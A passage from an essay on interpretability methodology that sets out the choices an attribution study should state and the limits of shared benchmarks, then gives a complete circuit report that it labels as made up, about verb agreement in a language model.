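### Stating the assumptions

All of this is useful only if readers know what the researchers computed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 taxonomy, proposes a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It rests on five choices that a study should state:

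| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent |
| Reference | what the input is compared with |
| Path | the route from the reference to the input, for methods that add up gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby |
| Conservation rule | what quantity a method such as LRP passes back through the network |

The value function matters for metrics as well as for attributions, because both involve removing features. If a study states it separately for the explanation method and the metric, readers can see whether the two match. "We sampled the missing features" isn't precise enough, because the features could be sampled conditional on the remaining features or without regard to them. According to the taxonomy, these are equivalent only if the features are independent.

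Checklists and shared benchmarks make choices visible, but they don't ensure that the choices are good. When everyone uses the same data, baseline and summary, the scores are comparable and nobody can pick the setting that favours their method. But a method can lead for years because it suits the setting the benchmark's designers chose. MIB's designers reduced this risk for circuits by publishing two scores, one for performance and one for closeness to the model. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of standardised results, which would help most if it stored scores for many settings instead of one.

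### What a complete report might look like

A full account can be short. The example below describes a circuit in a language model with 144 attention heads. **The circuit, the model and all the numbers are made up.**

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | With all MLPs running, 18 heads are enough for the model to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". We don't claim that the heads are necessary. |
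| Ablation | We replaced the output of every other head, at all positions, with its mean over 1,000 sentences from the same templates, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. |
| Metric | Logit of the right verb minus logit of the wrong one, averaged over 2,000 new sentences. Full model 3.2, circuit 2.7, fully ablated model 0.1. Normalised score: 2.6/3.1, or 84%. |
| Fixed in advance | The ablation, the metric and a pass mark of 80%. |
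| Alternatives tried | Resampling 71%, zero ablation 38%, mean ablation of edges 62%. We ran no others. |
| Control | 100 random sets of 18 heads with the same number in each layer: median 9%, highest 31%. |
| Spread | Absolute gap between the circuit's and the model's logit differences: median 0.4, 95th percentile 1.9, largest 4.6. The largest gaps came from sentences with two nouns between subject and verb. |
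| Errors | The model chose the wrong verb in 20 sentences. The circuit made the same mistake in 6 of them. |

The circuit passes the test its authors chose in advance, and a reader can also see where the claim is weak. The fall from 84% to 62% under edge ablation suggests that the heads rely on connections that a stricter account of the circuit would include. The 38% under zero ablation could mean that zeros disrupt the model, or that the other heads supply something the task needs, such as the information that a verb comes next. The last row would be a reason not to use the circuit to predict the model's mistakes.
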